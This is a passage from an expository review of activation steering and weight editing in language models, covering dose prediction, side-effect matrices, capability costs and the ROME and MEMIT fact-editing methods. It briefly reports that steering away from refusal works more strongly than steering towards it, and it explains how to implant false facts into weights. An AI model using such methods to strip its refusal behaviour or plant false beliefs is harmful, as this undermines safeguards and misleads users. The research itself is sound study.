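On five sets of commonsense and arithmetic questions, AUSteer raised the average accuracy of Gemma2-9B from 78.2% to 84.0%. The mean-difference method, which changed 3,584 activations, reached 81.1%, and the best rival method reached 82.1%. Choosing the activations at random gave 79.1%, so most of the gain came from the selection. Feng and colleagues compared AUSteer only with other steering methods, so a well-written prompt or fine-tuning might have done better. They searched for the best number of activations and the best strength, and also tuned the rival methods' settings. A better direction or choice of activations can make steering more effective, but it does not determine what strength to use.

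### Predicting the behaviour from the coefficient

The straight line in the two-number example might also hold for real models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) derives it from two assumptions. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The second is that a simple classifier along this direction gives the probability of the matching behaviour. Under these assumptions, adding m × v shifts the log odds of that behaviour by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt.

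They combine this with a second way to change behaviour, which is to put examples of it in the prompt. In Bayesian statistics, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, so it adds to the log odds. More examples provide more evidence, but with diminishing returns. For N examples and a steering coefficient m, their equation is:

log odds of the behaviour = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point without steering or examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly the examples add up. All four are fitted to measurements.

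If, for example, a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the last term of the equation is the square root of N. Without steering, the probability of the behaviour reaches 50% at 16 examples, because −4 + √16 = 0. With a steering coefficient of 1, it reaches 50% at four examples. With nine examples in the prompt, the same steering raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A small change in the coefficient can therefore have a large effect when the prompt has already brought the probability close to 50%, and almost no effect when the probability is far from 50%.

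Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", using statements that fit personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so making the model more agreeable would not have made it match the persona more often. They varied the coefficient over 33 values and the number of examples from 0 to 128, and averaged over 100 random prompts at each setting. They then held out a tenth of the coefficients at a time, fitted the four numbers to the rest, and predicted the behaviour at the held-out coefficients.

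The predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements across five personas. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98), Gemma-2-9B (0.97) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.98). The equation also predicted how many examples a model would need to reach the crossover point, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model already tended to match.

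These are among the best reported results for predicting a dose, and they come close to passing the second test of exactness. But a correlation does not bound the error, since predictions that were always ten points too high would still have a correlation of 1. The coefficients left out of the fit lay mostly between those used for it, so a developer would first have to measure the behaviour at several doses on the same model, and could then estimate it at doses in between. The behaviour was also a one-word answer whose probability one can read directly from the model's scores, and the equation describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts.

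The equation fails when steering is too strong. For Llama-3.1-8B, it held for coefficients between −3 and 3 with three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with the two nihilist ones. Beyond a certain strength, the probability of the matching answer moved towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, even with many examples in the prompt. The equation does not predict where this will happen. With another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the model may represent the concept in some other way, or that their vector failed to capture it.

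### How hard one can push before the text collapses

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) examines the upper limit on how much of a steering vector can be added, using the smallest possible steering vectors, which come from single neurons. In a feed-forward network, each neuron's activation multiplies one column of a weight matrix, and the result is added to the residual stream. That column is the neuron's steering vector. Adding a moderate amount of it sometimes switches a behaviour cleanly, but adding too much makes the model repeat itself or produce gibberish.

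Liu's explanation starts from a step that most transformers carry out before each attention or feed-forward block. This step, called normalisation, rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so that only its direction matters. A push therefore acts by rotating the residual stream towards v. Let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the original residual stream, g = m‖v‖/‖h‖. In a space with thousands of dimensions, v is usually almost at right angles to h, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the angle θ between the steered state and v satisfies

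cos θ = g/√(1 + g²)

With no added vector, cos θ is 0. It rises to 0.71 when the added vector is as long as the residual stream vector, and approaches 1 as the added vector grows. Measurements on six model designs matched this curve to two decimal places, which confirms the geometry but does not yet predict any behaviour.

Under the control-window law, a neuron can control a behaviour only if the trigger, the point on this scale where the behaviour switches, is below the ceiling, where the text collapses. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when it should add. Given sums to complete, the model kept adding until cos θ reached about 0.3, then switched to multiplying. Its answers began to collapse at about 0.75, and the ceiling was near 0.84. The push therefore had to be between 31% and about 155% of the residual stream's length.

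Liu acknowledges that the law is almost a definition, since "coherent control" just means that the behaviour has switched and the text has not collapsed. The law makes a prediction only if the trigger and the ceiling can be worked out beforehand, which is partly possible for the ceiling. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the text collapsed on average when the push was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B, it collapsed at 0.31 times. A single dimension accounts for nearly all of the residual stream's length in that model, so a push that is small relative to the total length can still overwhelm the other dimensions, which do most of the computation. A developer can measure the residual stream's length by running the model once on ordinary text, but still needs the multiple for that family of models.

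There is no such theory for the trigger, which Liu measures rather than derives from the weights. Its value is about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operation and about 0.6 for forcing answers into a fixed template. It also depends on the layer and on how much text the model has written.

In the main test, Liu recorded predictions for 15 new neurons in five model designs before steering them. The predicted ceiling was off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers. Because the curve flattens near the top, errors of this size make a large difference to the dose. If the predicted ceiling is 0.83, an error of 0.14 in either direction means the text could collapse when the push is anywhere from about one to four times as long as the residual stream. With an error of 0.07, the range is 1.2 to 2.1 times.

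Liu also predicted whether each neuron had a usable window, and was right for 11 of the 15. Always predicting "yes" would have been right for ten. Two of the mistakes were neurons in the last layers of Qwen models, where no push changed the behaviour, apparently because too few layers remained to act on the push. Liu had decided in advance to count such neurons as a separate case and not as evidence against the law. This makes the law harder to refute, and for a developer these are still failed predictions.

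### Adjusting the push at every layer

Later layers may amplify or weaken the effect of an added vector. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat this as a control engineering problem. They model the layers as successive moments in time and the residual stream as the state of a machine. They then use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for keeping a machine near a target with as little force as possible.

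1. For each layer k, they calculate a matrix A(k) that approximates how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The layers together then form a linear time-varying system, which means that each step is linear but has its own matrix.
2. They set a target for how strongly the concept should be present at each layer. The target is a chosen strength λ times the length of the mean-difference vector there.
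3. They look for the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the squared distance from the target and one for the squared size of the push. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer, so the push at layer 10 takes account of what the later layers will do to it.
4. While the model runs, they measure how strongly the concept is present and make the push proportional to what is missing.

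For a single layer and a single number, the push u that minimises (e − u)² + R × u² is e/(1 + R), where e is how far the state falls short of the target and R is the weight on the size of the push. When R = 1, the push closes half the gap. If the target is 6, a state at 4 then gets a push of 1 and a state at 5.5 gets a push of 0.25. The basic method would push both by the same amount.

The method uses one set of matrices for all prompts, which makes sense only if the true matrices are similar from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, their similarity was about 0.8 out of 1 in the early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, at only about 0.5 even for prompts about the same subject.

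Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the state can stray from its intended path. The bound grows with the initial distance, with any mismatch between that path and what the model does by itself, and with how strongly each layer curves away from its linear approximation. Ten test runs stayed within the bound at every layer. But the bound doesn't meet the third test of exactness, a prediction with a known margin, because the researchers had to estimate the curvature from sample runs, and an untested prompt could produce a larger value than any they saw.

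The bound also applies only to the activations, not to the behaviour. When models continued "Once upon a time" 500 times for each concept, a higher λ generally made the concept appear in more of the stories, but the shape of the curve differed between concepts. So the method can bring the activations close to a chosen value, but the resulting rate of the behaviour still has to be measured.

The method is very effective at changing behaviour. It cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B and from 3.7% to 0.22% on Qwen2.5-32B. The best of seven other steering methods reached 0.56% on the Llama model. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-32B's share of true answers rose from 57% to 87%, though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 83% to 75%. The researchers tuned λ and the penalty weights for the best results on the target behaviours.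 They found the dose that produced 0.12% by searching for it, and did not use the theory to predict the rate beforehand.

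## Why does steering fail on some inputs and alter other behaviours?

A dose-response curve usually shows an average over many prompts, so it can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of a behaviour by 0.3 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15, the same as for a vector that raises the probability by 0.15 on every input. Even a vector that works on every input may change other behaviours or make the model worse at arithmetic.

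### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets covered a single behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, they calculated the model's score for the answer that matched the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. If the model can choose only between these two, the difference equals the log odds of the matching answer.

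They measured this difference at seven steering coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. If the difference rises from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. If it falls from 1 to −0.5, the slope is −0.5, and the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The slopes clustered around one value for the most steerable behaviours, but often formed two clusters for the least steerable. Sometimes one cluster was positive and the other negative, so sizeable effects can cancel out to an average near zero.

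The question format explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the matching answer was labelled A or B so that the vector would not capture a preference for one letter. The models were still easier to steer when the matching answer had a particular letter, which differed between behaviours, so balancing the data is not enough to remove this bias. In some datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

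The researchers also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the original and altered prompts. This is a problem for developers, who usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do. It also means that steering does not yet meet the fifth test of exactness, a known range of valid inputs.

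How well steering works also depends on how narrowly the developer defines the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that broad targets gave the cleanest and most consistent steering on Qwen2.5-7B, while more detailed targets gave smaller and less regular gains.

### Predicting which vectors will work

A mean-difference vector is the average of the differences between the two activations in each matched pair. These differences may point in similar or very different directions, as three made-up behaviours with two pairs each illustrate. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

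| Differences within the two pairs | Steering vector | Cosine similarity to the vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 |

For the third behaviour, adding the vector moves the second prompt away from its own positive version, which might be how some reversals arise.

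According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026), Braun and colleagues (2025) showed that steering works better in Llama models when this agreement is high. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that both high agreement and a clear gap between the two groups of activations predict reliable steering.

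Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. For the vector (2, 0), the ratio is 4/2 = 2 if each group has a variance of 1, and 4/8 = 0.5 if each has a variance of 4. Across sets of questions and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they removed differences between sets or between layers. The agreement measure predicted steerability almost as well.

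To find out why, they generated artificial activations in which the concept's true direction was known. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. When the two groups are noisy and close together, averaging apparently gives the wrong direction.

A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and the ratio predicts the average slope for a set of questions but not which questions will reverse. Some of the correlation may also come from the vector's length, which affects both quantities. The ratio grows with length, and steerability is the change per unit of the coefficient, so a longer vector has a stronger effect at the same coefficient.

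*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), by contrast, tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and imitations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict whether steering succeeded. It also found that a trait becomes stronger as the coefficient rises, then weakens as it rises further. The two studies may disagree because they define success differently, since the slope of a line through multiple-choice scores does not show how strong a trait can become before it weakens. Until this is resolved, a poor ratio is at most a quick early warning that steering may fail.

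### A map of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its list of 67 behaviours includes empathy, humour, making the smallest possible change to a program, and strictness in refusing risky requests.

1. They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 on each Gemma model and for 47 on Qwen. They still measured the remaining behaviours but did not count them as steerable.
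2. For each vector, they looked for the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact, and took five evenly spaced values from it.
3. They generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at every value, about 128,000 answers per model.
4. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated each answer on all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the ratings. They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the coefficient range.

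The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B, the entry in the row for initiative and the column for giving examples is +0.91. This means that moving the initiative coefficient from one end of its range to the other raised the rating for giving examples by that many points, although nobody had asked for more examples.

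A vector that passed the fourth test of exactness would have a zero in every column of its row except its own. No model came close on average. After correction for multiple comparisons, between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors in a small control experiment changed the ratings by only about 0.007. Some behaviours were much easier to isolate than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

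A developer might accept small changes, such as those within a tolerance δ of half a point. Only 7% of the significant effects on Gemma-3-4B exceed that tolerance, or one to two per vector. On the other two models, 22% to 23% exceed it, or about seven per vector.

The side effects largely follow one pattern. Suppose we give each steering vector one number for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each measured behaviour one number for how strongly it responds to elaboration. The product of the two numbers estimates the matrix entry for that vector and behaviour, and these estimates account for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Vectors for initiative or detailed explanation make the model elaborate in many ways at once, and vectors for brevity do the reverse. Longer answers alone explain at most 19% of the effects.

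However, the pattern mainly describes the largest effects. About half of the significant effects lie mostly outside it, and so does most of the effect on the core safety behaviours in the Gemma models.

### Forecasting a side effect before steering

The usual quick check for side effects is to compute the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. If the politeness vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, the developer assumes that steering politeness will not affect refusal.

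This check cannot work in general, because cosine similarity is symmetric and side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. Any symmetric measure f has f(v₁, v₂) = f(v₂, v₁), so it gives the same prediction in both directions and must get one of the two signs wrong for these pairs. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrices, and the best of five variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector, which some developers use as a safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

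A separate experiment supports this. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared seven behaviours in four models and found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two behaviours' steering vectors and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When Raj ignored the signs of both measures, the correlation fell to 0.04.

Ong and colleagues' own method treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. It needs two things, both of which they learned from no more than about 2,000 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. One is a probe r for each behaviour, applied four or five layers after the point where the vector enters. The other is a matrix W that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. Multiplying the vector by W estimates what the push will have become by the time it reaches the probe:

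forecast effect of steering A on B = (W × v_A) · r_B

As a two-dimensional example, let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the usual check predicts no effect in either direction. Suppose W turns v_A into (1, 0.5) and leaves v_B unchanged, and the probes are r_A = (1, −0.4) and r_B = (0.2, 1).

- Steering A changes B by 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.
- Steering B changes A by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4.

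The method can therefore forecast opposite signs. Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours whose measured effects they had withheld. In the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The improvement over cosine similarity is less certain than the argument about symmetry implies. On pairs that both methods could forecast, the new method predicted the correct sign only 1 to 4 percentage points more often, which may be chance. It ranked side effects better, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28, and it also covers behaviours for which no steering vector works. But the effects it forecast to be largest included only about a fifth of those that actually were. Anyone who has already measured a matrix can find the largest effects more reliably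 by noting which behaviours tend to change no matter which one is steered.

The ratings may also be unreliable. A second model's ratings mostly matched the first's, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, the human and model rankings matched well for only four.

The forecast gives the direction of each change and a rough ranking of the changes, but the second test of exactness requires their size. A developer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check first, but would still have to check them.

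### How much capability a change costs

Raj asks how far one can shift a behaviour without the model losing more than a set number of percentage points on standard tests. The experiment covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination (making up facts). The behaviour score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour on two-choice questions.

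1. Compute a mean-difference vector at every layer and choose the layer at which steering changes the behaviour most.
2. At that layer, try coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each, measure the change in accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense, and calculate the lower end of its 95% confidence interval.
3. Reject a coefficient if the lower end for any of the three tests is below −ε, where ε is the budget of 1, 3 or 5 points.
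4. Among the remaining coefficients, take the one that changes the behaviour most in the desired direction. If none is acceptable, the coefficient is 0, which leaves the model as it was.
5. Freeze this choice and repeat all the measurements on new questions.

With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Coefficient | Gain in the behaviour | Worst lower end on the three tests | Budgets that allow it |
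|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 points | −0.8 points | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 9 points | −2.1 points | 3 and 5 |
| 1.5 | 14 points | −4.4 points | 5 |
| 2 | 16 points | −7.0 points | None |

The rule selects a coefficient of 0.5 for a budget of 1 point, 1 for a budget of 3 points, and 1.5 for a budget of 5 points.

The gains in behaviour largely persisted on new questions. Across 109 settings, the gains before and after freezing had a rank correlation of 0.945. The average gain was 12.5 points before and 12.4 after, and the two gains for each setting typically differed by about 2 points. Random vectors of the same length produced almost no gain. This consistency comes close to meeting the first test of exactness, at least for new questions of the same kind. It does not meet the second, because Raj had to steer each model to learn the gain.

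The limits on lost capability held less reliably. There were 56 cases for each limit, one for every combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. A setting passed if, on the new questions, the gain was clearly above zero and the loss on each of the three capability tests stayed within the limit.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
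| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings kept their gain, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may be statistical noise. Suppose steering changes 4% of the model's answers to 1,500 questions, correcting half of them and making the other half wrong. The true change in accuracy is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about −1 point, so checking a budget this small takes more questions.

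Noise may also explain part of the failures at 3 points, where 11 of the 55 settings met the capability limit on the first set of questions but missed it on the second. The rule selects the coefficient with the largest gain within the limit. That coefficient is often close to the limit, so some will have passed the first time by luck. A developer who relies on such a limit should leave some margin.

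The limits also apply only to the three named tests. With settings chosen under a 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of 64 school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Because the set was so small, the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by 6.6% on a sample of Wikipedia articles. A longer list of protected tests would have caught both losses.

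### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also used the settings for the 3-point budget to steer models as they wrote full answers, with 24 prompts for each behaviour. Another model, which was not told how Raj had steered each answer, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
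| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, and steering away from hallucination produced slightly more hallucination than no steering. Raj excluded prompts where Llama 3.1 did not finish its answer within 4,096 tokens. No person checked the ratings, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

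These results also suggest that the dose predictions of Bigelow and colleagues, which were accurate for one-word answers, may not hold when the model writes a paragraph.

Steering carried over somewhat better to multiple-choice questions on new subjects. Raj took sycophancy vectors made from questions about politics and applied them to questions about language technology, and vice versa. The effect kept its direction in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically clear in only nine. Where a vector had clearly worked on its original subject, the median effect on the new subject was less than half as large.

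### Is a prompt better?

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used up to 500 target concepts and 15 measures, among them fluency, relevance, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. For methods with a strength setting, they varied the strength and plotted the whole curve of effect against side effects, whereas Raj studied one method and picked single points on the curve.

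No activation steering method made either model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. The tests included AUSteer, which Feng and colleagues had compared only with other steering methods. The table shows results for the smaller model, with each method at its best overall setting. All numbers are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

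| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a few added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR, which learns a vector and adjusts its strength for each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
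| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR's answers expressed the concept more strongly than the prompted answers did, but were less relevant to the question. The plain mean-difference vector did worse than the prompt in every column. Most of the experiments on side effects and reliability use this vector, so newer methods may have fewer problems than those experiments suggest.

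Yang and colleagues also tested the vectors, which came from English examples, on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The gain in the target concept mostly persisted, but relevance fell more than it had in English for 11 of the 13 methods. A developer who tested only in English would therefore have underestimated this side effect for most of the methods.

The overall ranking of the methods depends on how one weights the side effects. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds with equal weight, and the ranking differed from one kind to another. In some cases, weak steering even improved the model on measures it was not meant to affect. Steering also has a practical advantage over prompting, since a developer can adjust its strength smoothly by changing a coefficient, but raising the coefficient generally increased the side effects as well. *How Controllable Are Large Language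 Models?* found the same with two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers became less fluent and followed instructions less closely beyond a moderate steering strength.

### Larger models

All these models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest language models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that mean-difference steering of refusal was less effective in larger models. At every size, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Comparing the models requires some care because the same coefficient can be a stronger push in one than in another.

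A weaker effect can still be predictable. Bigelow and colleagues' equation fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well as the 8-billion-parameter version, but only on average, so it would not have revealed individual inputs on which steering had the opposite effect. Side effects also occur in larger models. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B to be more truthful, it lost some general knowledge.

A major developer could easily supply the computing time for larger tests. By Ong and colleagues' figures, a full cross-effect matrix took roughly 200 hours on a single high-end processor, about half of it for the ratings. For a model with 70 billion parameters, generating the answers might take ten times as long, but the ratings would take no longer.

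## How precisely can a single fact or skill be edited in the weights?

A change to the weights lasts, whereas steering works only while someone applies it, and it affects every input. A weight change can also target something much narrower than sycophancy or refusal, such as the model's answer to a question about where a building is. The best-known methods locate the weights that supply a fact and rewrite them with a formula.

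### Locating a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for the activations that let a model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find them, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times.

1. Run the model normally and record every activation.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
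3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations at one layer and one token. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

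### Making one key return a new value

ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a store. The vector that enters it is a key k, which stands for the subject, and the output v = Wk is a value, which holds what the model recalls about it. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns the value v\* for one key k\* and disturbs the existing keys K and values V as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

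The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ records how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody can list these keys, so the researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights W = (2, 1). Four existing keys are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The layer returns 3 for the key (1, 1), and we want it to return 8.

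1. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k\* is 1.25.
2. The output is 5 too low, so Λ = 5/1.25 = 4.
3. Adding 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4) to W gives (3, 5), and the key now returns 8.

The four common keys return 3 instead of 2, and the rare key returns 5 instead of 1. The sum of squared errors is 4 × 1² + 4² = 20. Adding 2.5 to both weights would have given 31.25. The formula puts most of the change where it affects few existing keys, but it cannot leave every key's output unchanged. A developer can calculate the change in this layer's output for any key before making the edit. As with steering, however, there is no formula for what the later layers will do with the new output.

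To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key by averaging the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value, which is an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The formula inserts this key-value pair.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of false statements they wrote for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures.

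These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, and the text that edited models write can include false claims that were not part of the edit. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. A model that now places the Space Needle in Paris can still name it as Seattle's landmark, and changing that takes a second edit. The researchers did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. A skill such as multiplication has no subject, so it is unclear what the key would be.

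### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise, the smallest total squared error over old and new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, R is their target outputs minus their current outputs, and C₀ replaces C and includes a weight that sets how much the old facts count. In the two-input example, this formula raises the new key's output from 3 to about 5.8 instead of 8, but the common keys' outputs change by only 0.56 instead of 1.

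MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J gave the right answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the researchers reworded the question. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the three scores were 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9%.

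### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME worked best at about the layers and tokens that causal tracing had picked out, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary or the best choice. The paper reports "surprising differences" between the locations that tracing identifies and those where editing works.

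Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" and layer 6 adds nothing. An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, but layer 5 still adds 3 to "Seattle", and this may affect the answer to a question that doesn't trigger the edit.

### Facts that follow from the edited one

When a fact changes, others must change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects and test them with six kinds of question. In their example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a brother of the musician Prince.

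| Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Now includes Prince |
| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No change |
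| Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

One study applied three editing methods to five models, using a benchmark of 5,000 edits. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the benchmark's six tests. Larger models did better, and edits to facts about well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, scored best. The model can then reason from that statement, whereas a weight edit has to change the model's answer to every question that depends on the fact.

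### Scores under realistic conditions

Early papers on model editing often reported success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of them correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. With ROME, one of the six methods, it answered 58.5% correctly.

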